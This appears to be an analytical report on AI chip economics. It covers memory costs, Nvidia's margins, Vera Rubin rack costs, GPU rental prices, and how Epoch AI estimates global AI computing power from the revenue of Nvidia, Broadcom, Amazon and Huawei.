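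Prices of ordinary memory rose first. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that long-term contracts kept HBM prices steadier, which narrowed the price gap between the two. Nvidia had planned to use a cheaper type of memory in a version of its next chip, Rubin, meant for the stage in which a model reads its input. It then began to consider HBM for this version too, partly because the cheaper memory no longer saved as much money.

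Contracts only delay a price rise, because buyers eventually have to renew them. Nvidia tried to secure supply by committing to purchases far in advance. Its total supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter ending January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By August, its commitments for memory alone had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Some of this increase comes from larger orders, so it does not measure the rise in prices.

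If memory prices rise, how much profit Nvidia loses depends on whether it can charge its customers more. The table shows the effect on a B200 if they doubled while memory makers' own costs stayed the same.

| | Before | Nvidia keeps its price | Nvidia passes on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip | $32,000 | $32,000 | $35,660 |
| Production cost | $6,400 | $10,060 | $10,060 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $25,600 | $21,940 | $25,600 |
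| Nvidia's gross margin | 80% | 69% | 72% |
| Memory makers' gross profit | $1,830 | $5,490 | $5,490 |
| Memory makers' gross margin | 50% | 75% | 75% |

In both cases, memory makers earn three times as much per chip. In the last column, Nvidia's profit is unchanged, but its margin falls by eight percentage points because the price is higher. To keep an 80% margin, Nvidia would have to charge about $50,300, raising the price by five dollars for every dollar of extra cost.

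Nvidia's profit can therefore grow while its margin falls, and a falling margin doesn't show that Nvidia has absorbed the higher cost itself. At its forecast revenue of $130 billion and a margin of 71.5%, its gross profit in the quarter ending January 2027 would be $93 billion, up from about $87 billion the quarter before. Memory makers have gained a larger share of the money spent on AI hardware, but Nvidia's profit is still growing because it sells more. Customers will bear more of the cost in fiscal 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia has revised its pricing for that year because costs are rising.

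### Memory in a Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in August 2026. The main product is a rack called the VR NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera central processors and 36 switch chips. Nvidia has not disclosed an average price for the rack. The amount of memory in it gives an idea of how much its cost depends on memory prices.

| Part | Number | Memory per part | Memory per rack | Added cost if memory rises by $10 per GB |
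|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 72 | 288 GB of HBM | 20.7 TB | $207,000 |
| Vera processor | 36 | 1,024 to 1,536 GB of ordinary memory | 37 to 55 TB | $369,000 to $553,000 |

The rack holds about two to three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. Estimates that cover only the GPU module, such as Epoch AI's for the B200, leave out the ordinary memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the HBM would cost $311,000 per rack before packaging losses. Ordinary memory costs less per gigabyte, but its price has risen faster, and the Vera processor can hold three times as much of it as its predecessor, Grace.

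Nvidia also supplies more of the data centre than it used to. On the August earnings call, Kress said Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity had grown from about $18 billion with the H100's generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The last figure includes central processors, several kinds of networking and a separate chip for generating text quickly, so the 60% rise from Blackwell doesn't mean that the price of a GPU rose 60%.

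### Is the production cost of computing speed still falling?

From the H100 to Blackwell, production cost grew more slowly than speed. The GB200, which uses the same kind of GPU as the B200, is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in FP8. If the GPU costs 1.7 times as much to make, the production cost per unit of FP8 speed fell about 30% over the roughly two years between the generations, or about 17% a year. Comparing FP4 on the GB200 with FP8 on the H100 would give a decline of about 42% a year, but most of the difference comes from the shorter number format.

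According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin performs 35,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 without skipping zeros, 3.5 times as many as the GB200. The gain is the same in FP8 but only 1.6-fold in 16-bit formats, because Nvidia widened the matrix units only for the shorter formats. Memory bandwidth rises 2.75-fold. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for running models, but that figure depends on how many zeros the data contain, and many engineers doubt that real tasks will reach it.

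Epoch AI's method for the B200 can also give a rough production cost for Rubin, which has the same number of large logic dies (two) and memory stacks (eight). The calculation below doubles the B200's costs for dies, packaging and assembly to allow for a newer manufacturing process and a more complex package. It keeps the pass rate at 79% and varies the price of HBM, which is the largest unknown. The last three columns compare Rubin with the B200, whose cost per unit is set to 1.

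| HBM price per GB | Cost of a Rubin GPU | Memory's share, with losses | Cost per unit of FP8 or FP4 speed | Cost per unit of 16-bit speed | Cost per unit of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $10,900 | 50% | 0.49 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| $30 | $16,400 | 67% | 0.73 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| $45 | $21,800 | 75% | 0.98 | 2.13 | 1.24 |

At the price Epoch AI assumed for the B200's memory, FP8 and FP4 speed would cost half as much to produce as it did with Blackwell. If the price of HBM had doubled, the saving would be about a quarter, and if it had tripled, almost nothing. 16-bit speed would cost more in all three cases. These results depend on the assumed cost of the other parts. If the dies, packaging and assembly cost the same as for a B200, 16-bit speed would be about 20% cheaper with memory at $15 per gigabyte.

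Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt provides another rough check. A gigawatt of Blackwell equipment sells for $25 billion, so at a 75% margin it costs Nvidia about $6.3 billion. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment sells for $40 billion. At a 72.5% margin, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028, it costs $11 billion, or 76% more. A Rubin GPU uses up to 2,300 watts, compared with about 1,200 for a Blackwell GPU, so a gigawatt powers fewer Rubin GPUs and provides about 1.8 times as much FP8 speed. On these figures, the cost per unit of speed falls by only about 4%, or by at most 24% if the GPUs run at Nvidia's more efficient 1,800-watt setting. The Vera Rubin total also covers more kinds of equipment, so the comparison overstates the Rubin GPUs' cost.

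Both calculations suggest that the production cost of FP8 speed is still falling, but that expensive memory has offset much of the decline. Blackwell began shipping in volume about 21 months before Vera Rubin, so the first row of the table implies a decline of about 34% a year, and the second about 16%.

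## Do chip makers' margins hide a faster fall in cost?

If Nvidia raised its margin while the price of each computation was falling, its production cost must have fallen even faster. Its high margins might therefore hide part of the fall in cost, but its margin on AI chips has been flat or falling since 2023. Competition could later force the margin down and give buyers the savings Nvidia had kept, though they can gain from removing the margin only once.

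### How a rising margin slows the fall in prices

A product's price is its production cost divided by 1 − m, where m is the gross margin. If the margin goes from m₀ to m₁ and production cost stays the same, the price is multiplied by (1 − m₀) / (1 − m₁). Nvidia's company-wide margin rose from 57% in fiscal 2023 to 75% in fiscal 2025. At constant production cost, that rise would multiply the price by 0.43 / 0.25 = 1.72. A product that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,326 at the lower margin and $4,000 at the higher one.

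A factor of 1.72 spread over two years is 31% a year. The table shows how much this would slow the improvement that buyers see.

| Yearly growth in speed per dollar of production cost | Total after two years | Speed per dollar of price after two years | Yearly growth that buyers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.58 | −24% |
| 31% | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 49% | 2.22 | 1.29 | 14% |
| 95% | 3.82 | 2.22 | 49% |

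Extrapolating the 14% growth rate would give too pessimistic a forecast even if competition never lowered the margin. Once the margin stopped rising, prices would fall as fast as production costs, and growth would return to 49%.

Changes in margins distort the trend less over longer periods. The MIT group's estimate of 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs covers 18 years. If margins on those GPUs rose by the same amount over the whole period, production costs improved by about 45% a year, only four percentage points more.

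Margins also can't hide a faster decline for long, because they can't exceed 100%. If performance per dollar of production cost grew 95% a year while performance per dollar for buyers grew only 49%, Nvidia's margin would have to rise from 75% to 94% in five years and to 98% in ten.

### Did Nvidia's margin on AI chips rise?

The rise in Nvidia's overall margin from 57% to 75% is a poor measure of how its margin on AI chips changed. Write-downs of unsold stock lowered the overall margin in fiscal 2023, and that margin also depends on the mix of products Nvidia sells. Suppose a company earns a 78% margin on data-centre products and 50% on everything else. If data-centre products grow from half of its sales to 90%, its overall margin rises from 64% to 75%, even though no price or production cost has changed. Applying the formula to the overall margin would wrongly suggest that the company had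 raised its prices by 45% relative to its costs.

Something similar happened at Nvidia between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Its company-wide margin rose from 72.7% to 75.0%, while its data-centre margin stayed at 78%, according to S&P Global (2026). Analysts expected the data-centre margin to fall to 74.0% in fiscal 2026, as Nvidia introduced its Blackwell chips, and recover to 76.4% the year after. Part of the fall came from the charge for unsold H20 chips, which lowered the company's margin by about two percentage points. Without that charge, the data-centre margin would have been about 76%.

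These fiscal years nearly match calendar years 2023 to 2025, the period of Epoch AI's 49% estimate. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of the chips that companies bought rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. Nvidia's data-centre margin was stable from 2023 to 2024, so it did not hide a faster fall in production costs. From 2024 to 2025, the margin fell from 78% to 76%, which lowered prices by about 8% relative to production costs. Without this effect, the 91% gain would have been about 75%, if all the chips in the sample followed Nvidia's margin. Production costs therefore fell slightly more slowly than prices over the whole period.

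Estimates for individual chips show the same pattern. From the H100 to the B200, the production cost per unit of FP8 performance fell by about 30%, but the price fell more, by 54%, because the margin dropped from about 87% to 80%.

Margins may have hidden more of the fall in cost when the H100 replaced the A100. In early 2023, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, a small gain for a new generation. If Nvidia earned a much lower margin on the A100 than on the H100, performance per dollar of production cost rose by more than 27%. With an A100 margin of 75%, for example, it would have risen to about 2.4 times the A100's level.

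### A one-time gain or a faster trend

A stable margin, however high, doesn't affect how fast prices fall. If production cost falls by a third, so does the price, whether the margin is 50% or 90%.

If Nvidia cut its margin on a chip from 80% of the price to zero and sold it at production cost, the price would fall to a fifth, and a dollar would buy five times as much computing. At the usual growth rate of 49% a year, that gain takes about four years (ln 5 ÷ ln 1.49 = 4.0). After the cut, prices could fall only as fast as production costs. Cutting the margin from 80% to 50%, which is close to AMD's, would multiply computing per dollar by 2.5, equal to 2.3 years of growth at the usual rate.

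Mistaking this kind of gain for a faster trend can cause large errors. Suppose computing per dollar of production cost keeps growing by 49% a year while competition removes the whole 80% margin over four years. The computing a buyer gets per dollar would then grow by about 123% a year for four years and by 49% a year after that. After ten years, a dollar would buy 270 times as much computing as at the start. A forecaster who extended the rate from the first four years over the whole decade would predict a gain of about 3,000 times.

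### How much of a data centre's cost is Nvidia's margin?

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training systems will grow much more slowly once companies can't keep raising their spending. Growth would then depend on hardware price-performance, and the post puts its improvement at about 1.4-fold a year. Participants in an online discussion of the post disagreed about how much a fall in margins would help.

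One participant expected this rate to continue until 2045 if nobody builds artificial general intelligence before then. In that forecast, speed per square millimetre of chip grows 1.25-fold a year and manufacturing gets about 5% more efficient a year. The rest is "a 4x one-time gain" from a gradual fall in Nvidia's margin, which adds 7% a year when spread over twenty years. The other two factors alone give 31% a year (1.25 × 1.05), so the forecast of 1.4-fold annual growth depends on margins continuing to fall for two decades.

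Another participant replied that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, and that it won't fall to zero. They cited an estimate of about $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, of which $22 billion pays for Nvidia's GPU hardware. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be $16.5 billion, or a third of the total, so a quarter is somewhat low. But the objection is correct, because the fourfold gain applies only to someone who buys nothing but chips, and a company that trains models also has to pay for memory, networking, buildings and power equipment.

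If a chip designer's gross profit makes up a share s of the total cost, removing it lets the same budget buy 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much computing. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) summarises a cost breakdown by the investment research firm Bernstein, which estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion. Bernstein puts a rack with 72 GB200s at $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for physical infrastructure.

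| Item | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% |
| Central processors | 3% |
| Networking | 13% |
| Storage | 1–1.5% |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | Nearly a third |

Bernstein puts Nvidia's gross profit at 29% of the total cost per gigawatt, using a margin of about 70%. That profit is slightly more than 70% of the spending on GPUs, which is consistent with the margin if Nvidia also supplies the central processors. Without this profit, a gigawatt would cost $10 billion less, so the same money would buy 1.4 times as much computing. That increase equals about ten months of growth at 49% a year.

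The discussion under Nesov's post also includes a much higher estimate, intended as an upper limit. It assumes that a data centre with 100,000 H100s costs $49,000 per chip and that 90% of each server's price is avoidable profit. The table compares these estimates with the fivefold gain from selling only the chip at cost.

| Basis | Share of cost that is profit | More computing for the same money | Equivalent at 49% a year |
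|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reply, as stated | 25% | 1.3 times | 9 months |
| Bernstein | 29% | 1.4 times | 10 months |
| Forum reply, recalculated at a 75% margin | 33% | 1.5 times | 1.0 years |
| Forum upper limit for H100s | 62% | 2.6 times | 2.4 years |
| B200 chip alone | 80% | 5 times | 4.0 years |

The participant who calculated the upper limit also worked out its effect on Nesov's forecast. At 1.4-fold growth a year, training systems would take 22.5 years to grow 2,000-fold, and removing the margins would shorten that by 2.8 years. If margins fell before 2030, most of the benefit would come during the current boom, and the slowdown afterwards would look even sharper. The same participant doubted that one-time gains can be cleanly separated from the long-run trend, since the trend is probably made up of many such gains, such as shorter number formats and matrix units. But a forecaster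 can expect engineers to find more improvements of that kind, whereas a margin that has fallen to zero can't provide another gain.

Bernstein's total of $35 billion per gigawatt may be too low. Nvidia gave a figure of $50–60 billion on an earnings call in August 2025. Bernstein suggests that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive generations, and considers its own total more consistent with what Broadcom and AMD say they could earn per gigawatt. But Nvidia also puts its potential revenue from a gigawatt of Blackwell equipment at $25 billion, much more than Bernstein's figure for GPUs. At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit on that revenue would be 31–38% of the $50–60 billion. Without that profit, the same money would buy 1.5 to 1.6 times as much computing.

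Construction cost also understates chips' share of the cost of computing, because chips wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. If the computing hardware in Bernstein's estimate lasts five years and the infrastructure fifteen, the yearly cost is $4.0 billion for hardware, $1.0 billion for infrastructure and $1.3 billion for electricity. Nvidia's profit is $2.0 billion, or 32%, of the $6.3 billion total. Without that profit, the same money would buy about 1.5 times as much computing. These figures leave out interest, which would raise the share of the longer-lived infrastructure.

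### What custom chips save

Companies that design their own chips already avoid Nvidia's margin, so their costs suggest how far competition could lower prices. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Most of the gap could be because Epoch AI uses procurement costs for TPUs and sale prices for Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia earns an 80% margin on the GB300, cutting it to the 50–65% that Broadcom probably earns on TPUs would raise the GB300's performance per dollar to between 4.1 and 5.8 times that of an H100. The remaining gap partly overstates the TPU v6e's advantage, because the chip has little memory and Epoch AI's measure counts only arithmetic.

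The newer TPU v7 is a better comparison, since its memory and rated speed are close to those of a GB200. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated the full cost of owning each chip, including its share of the server and network. A TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less than a GB200, and its peak speed is about 10% lower, so a dollar buys Google about 1.6 times as much speed (0.9 / 0.56). Google adds its own margin when it rents the chips to others, so their cost is at most about 30% lower, and a dollar buys them about 1.3 times as much speed. Google thus keeps about half of the advantage.

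These gains are close to the 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold range from the data-centre breakdowns, although the TPU's cost still includes Broadcom's margin. Bernstein estimates a smaller gain for custom chips, with the same money buying nearly 19% more racks if the chips carry a 50% margin instead of 70%. The Investing.com article also calls this a 19% saving, but 19% more racks for the same money means each rack costs 16% less.

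Patel and colleagues report that, under Anthropic's agreement with Google, Broadcom will sell Anthropic 400,000 TPU v7s in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Bernstein's figure for the computing hardware in a GB200 rack works out to about $47,000 per GPU. Anthropic will also rent 600,000 TPUs from Google at an estimated $1.60 an hour each.

Patel and colleagues think Anthropic could pay 52% less for each operation on these rented TPUs than on a GB300. This assumes it reaches 40% of peak speed on the TPU but only 30% on the GB300. If it reached the same share of peak on both, the saving would be about 36%. SemiAnalysis published its first independent tests of the TPU v7 running models in September 2026. The chip delivered 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in the best case, and typically less than that.

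Competition can lower a customer's costs without lowering Nvidia's margin. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers to invest in its largest customers rather than cut prices, because a falling gross margin would alarm investors. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia hardware this way, merely because it could have bought TPUs instead. OpenAI gives Nvidia shares in return, so the investment isn't the same as a discount. Still, some customers may be paying less than before even though Nvidia's margin has stayed at 75%.

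### Rental prices and scarcity

Lower chip makers' margins will mean lower prices for buyers only if enough chips are available. Rental prices show how tight the market is because they change much faster than purchase prices. The H100 is a convenient example because the chip has stayed the same since 2022. The figures below come from several price series that are not exactly comparable.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
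|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform for computing |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised rents |

The first two figures appear in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), a blog post from an infrastructure company. The post attributes the fall to more than 300 new providers entering the market. Its headline decline of 64% starts from a rent of $8 an hour in late 2024, which was far above the index then, so the index's decline of 23% is probably closer to what most customers saw.

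Rents then rose again in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rents were up 40%, mainly because demand for AI coding tools and open-weight models had jumped. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries*, Nvidia said in August that limited supply was holding back its growth and that it could otherwise probably double its revenue in the next fiscal year. Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while it can't fill its orders.

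If Nvidia did cut prices during a shortage, the cloud companies could keep the savings. An H100 costs its owner roughly $1.42 an hour, so the owner's margin is about 40% at a rent of $2.36 and 57% at $3.28. This extra profit comes from scarcity, and it would persist, or even grow, if Nvidia charged less. The B200's rent shows the same effect. According to 정, it was $6.75 an hour in September 2026, about twice the rent of an H100. Customers pay for the work a chip does, and a B200 does more than twice as much as an H100, though it costs only about a quarter more to buy than an H100 did in 2025.

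The shortage may have begun to ease late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in November 2026. If the excess lasts, cloud companies' margins will probably shrink before Nvidia's, because rents can change within weeks while Nvidia's prices depend on orders placed long before delivery.

The price of renting hardware can also diverge from the price of what it produces. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) found that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI models' output fell sharply. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

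### Do high margins pay for progress?

Part of Nvidia's margin pays for the research behind its next chips. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's post argued that hardware needs exponentially growing research spending to keep improving at a steady rate. If spending on chips levelled off, Nvidia's research budget would too, and improvement might nearly stop. Another participant replied that advances in semiconductors take many years, so the spending boom of the 2020s could still bring improvements in the 2030s.

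Nvidia's gross margin is much larger than it needs to fund its research. In the quarter ending July 2026, it had revenue of $96.2 billion, production and other direct costs of about $24 billion, and research spending of $7.1 billion. If it had sold the same products for $31.1 billion, about a third of what it charged, it could still have paid for the direct costs and the research. Its gross margin would then have been 23%, but it would have had nothing left for other expenses or profit.

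Other companies' research also matters. A participant in the same discussion estimated that speed per unit of chip area grew 1.35-fold a year at constant precision, with denser transistors contributing 1.25-fold and Nvidia's designs only about 1.1-fold. Chip factories and their equipment suppliers develop denser transistors and fund that work from their own revenue. Nvidia's chief scientist gives design far more credit, saying that manufacturing contributed only 2.5-fold to the thousandfold gain in chip speed over ten years. If that is right, a large cut to Nvidia's research would do more harm.

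Falling sales would threaten this research more than falling margins alone would. If Nvidia sold half as many products, it would need a gross margin of 37% to cover the same research budget. It would also have less reason to spend that much, because it would have to spread the cost of each new design over fewer chips.

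## How is the world's AI computing power worked out from company revenue?

No chip maker regularly publishes how many AI chips it sells, so researchers infer the number, mostly from company accounts. The main public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the total, and the estimate of their number is the most reliable because Nvidia reports the relevant revenue every quarter.

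### From Nvidia's accounts to a number of chips

The method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has five steps:

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue, the part of its data-centre revenue that comes from processors and servers.
2. Remove software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at 1–5% of the total. They brought in about $2 billion in 2024.
3. Split the rest by chip model, mainly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls.
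4. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips.
5. Multiply each number by the chip's 8-bit speed relative to the H100. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

| Period | Data-centre revenue (billion dollars) | Compute revenue (billion dollars) | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – January 2023 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 75% (assumed) |
| February 2023 – January 2024 | 47.5 | 38.9 | 82% |
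| February 2024 – January 2025 | 115.3 | 102.3 | 89% |
| February – October 2025 | 131.4 | 111.0 | 84% |

For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from its first Blackwell chips for the quarter ending 26 January 2025. Removing 2.5% for software and cloud services leaves about $10.7 billion. Dividing that by $37,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for a GB200, gives about 290,000 chips, or 730,000 H100-equivalents.

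Nvidia's quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes sales are constant within each one. Of the 91 days in this quarter, 65 fell in 2024, so 207,000 of the chips count toward that year. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 201,000 for the last quarter of 2024, so the simplified calculation comes close to the full model.

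The third step requires the most judgement. Nvidia's executives sometimes say what share of a quarter's compute revenue came from a new generation of chips, such as "nearly 70%" for Blackwell in early 2025, but they seldom separate similar models. They have never split H100 sales from those of the H200, which is equally fast but has more memory, so Epoch AI counts the two together. It estimates that the extra memory adds about $4,000 to the price, so if the H200 sold better than expected, the same revenue represents fewer chips.

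### Networking and servers

Networking equipment connects chips to each other, and large clusters can't work without it. But dividing networking revenue by the price of a GPU would count cables and switches as GPUs. Including that revenue would raise the chip count by 13% for the year to January 2025 and by 18% for the nine months after that.

Servers are harder to exclude because Nvidia reports them together with its chips. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that a server with eight H100s cost about $270,000, including $195,000 for the GPUs. Dividing the price of the whole server by the price of one GPU gives 11 GPUs instead of eight. The right divisor is therefore Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU shipped, which is higher than the price of a GPU alone.

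For the H100, the difference was probably small on average. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled most of the servers, and one 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue. If those servers cost 38% more than the GPUs inside them, the parts other than GPUs made up 5.5% of data-centre revenue. Some of that was networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately.

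Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so the price of each chip is less certain. SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue, and part goes to other suppliers. Epoch AI uses $33,000–42,000 for a GB200, which it calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range, and about $38,000–49,000 for a GB300.

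### The Hopper check

Nvidia has disclosed enough about two generations of chips to test the method. The first is Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said that up to October Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, not counting China. Epoch AI's split of compute revenue assigns about $126 billion to the same chips.

| Hopper revenue | Average price | Number of chips |
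|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Nvidia) | $25,000 | 4.0 million |
| $126 billion (Epoch AI) | $25,000 | 5.0 million |
| $126 billion | $30,000 | 4.2 million |
| $126 billion | $31,500 | 4.0 million |

Epoch AI prefers an average price of about $30,000 per chip, because Nvidia is unlikely to have rounded 5 million chips down to 4 million. The full model, which uses a different price for each year, gives 4.3 million chips. Its count is therefore within 8% of Nvidia's, although its revenue figure is 26% higher.

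Nobody has fully explained the missing $26 billion. Server parts and rounding could account for some of it. Epoch AI also ignores the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, so L40 sales end up in the Hopper total, but one analyst expected the L40 to bring in only $2–3 billion in 2023. Epoch AI may have assigned too little revenue to the older A100 or to Blackwell.

The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions to fit Nvidia's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the analysts found in January 2026 that their code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper count above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back close to its original value.

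### The Blackwell check

Epoch AI's model gives a total of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. Huang's slide showed 6 million, but he was counting the two dies in each GPU separately. The comparable figure is 3 million, and Epoch AI's count is 15% lower. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 2.54 million GPUs contain about 5 million dies rather than 6 million.

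Epoch AI's figure of 2.54 million GPUs corresponds to about $100 billion of revenue at the middle of its price ranges. If Nvidia sold 3 million for the same amount, the average price was $33,000. That is at the bottom of the range for the GB200 and well below the range for the GB300. Epoch AI suggests that its prices may be slightly too high, or that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions that don't come in racks.

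Some revenue may also have been assigned to the wrong chip generation. Moving $10 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would remove about 330,000 Hopper chips and add 250,000 Blackwell chips. The Hopper count would then match Nvidia's 4 million, and the Blackwell gap would shrink by more than half. Epoch AI thinks a large error of this kind is unlikely because Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were fairly specific.

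The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips. The model gives 6.8 million for the two generations combined, compared with Nvidia's 7 million. The errors cancel less fully in computing power because a Blackwell chip is more powerful than one from the earlier generation. If every Blackwell chip is as fast as a GB200, the model gives 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's figures give 11.6 million.

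### How a wrong price changes the count

The number of chips is revenue divided by price, so a price 10% too high gives 9% too few chips, and a price 10% too low gives 11% too many. Epoch AI uses a price range of $22,000 to $30,000 per chip for Hopper chips sold in 2025. The same revenue implies 36% more chips at the lowest price in that range than at the highest.

Epoch AI's estimate of performance per dollar relies on many of the same chip prices as the revenue-based estimate of computing power. If the assumed price of Blackwell chips is too high, the estimates of computing power sold and of improvement in performance per dollar will both be too low. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

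Epoch AI runs its models thousands of times with different prices and revenue shares to get a 90% interval for each type of chip. For the third quarter of 2024, the estimate for the H100 and H200 is 791,000 chips, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. For Google's TPU v6e, which had just entered production, it is 40,000 chips, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000.

### Google's TPUs

Google keeps most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI starts with the AI semiconductor revenue that Broadcom, the supplier, reports, and subtracts sales of networking products and other customers' chips. In Broadcom's 2024 fiscal year, AI semiconductors brought in $12.2 billion, including $8–8.5 billion from custom chips. Meta disclosed paying Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's revenue from Google was about $12 billion.

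The next step is to find the price of a TPU, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI estimates the production cost part by part, as for the B200, then adds Broadcom's gross margin. The number of chips is

chips = spending × (1 − gross margin) ÷ production cost

The estimate of Google's computing power therefore depends on the assumed margin. The table shows the effect for $1 billion spent on TPU v7s that cost $5,000 each to make. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

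| Assumed margin | Price per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | 100,000 | 230,000 |
| 60% | $12,500 | 80,000 | 184,000 |
| 65% | $14,300 | 70,000 | 161,000 |

Raising the assumed margin from 50% to 65%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range, lowers the estimated computing power by 30%. Outside estimates of the price differ too much to show which margin is right. One research firm put the TPU v7 at $8,000 and another analyst at $13,000, while Epoch AI's median is $12,000.

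The mix of TPU models matters even more. A TPU v5e costs Google about $2,700 and counts as 0.2 H100s, while a TPU v6e costs about $4,100 and counts as 0.93, so the newer chip provides about three times as much computing power per dollar. In January 2026, after consulting experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches production to new models faster than it had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% and their total cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%.

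TPUs have since become a much larger part of the total. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that the computing power of these shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That revenue includes both networking and custom chips, so estimates of custom chip spending depend on the split between them. Earlier in the year, Broadcom expected networking to rise from a third of AI revenue to 40%. If it did, an analyst who still assumed a third would overestimate spending on custom chips by 11%.

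### Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon doesn't report what it spends on its Trainium chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the company had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2s, based largely on two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the two sites held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025. In a note in the published data, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

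The difficulty was estimating what share of all Trainium2s these sites held. Epoch AI assumes that they held 70–85% of Anthropic's chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the two sites held 58% of all Trainium2s, for a total of about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's own simulation of this method gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

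Amazon then announced on 5 February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. The two sites had held about three quarters of the chips. Since a Trainium2 counts as 0.67 H100s, the revision removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents. The new figure is somewhat uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or in operation. It also excludes the Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025.

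### Huawei and the smaller suppliers

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates of shipments. The analysts disagree about how many chips Huawei produced in 2025 and how many of those were the older Ascend 910B rather than the faster 910C. Epoch AI relies most on SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed than the figures Bernstein and others have given to the press. The last column shows the counts in H100 equivalents, using Epoch AI's average speeds of 0.35 H100s for the 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

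| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

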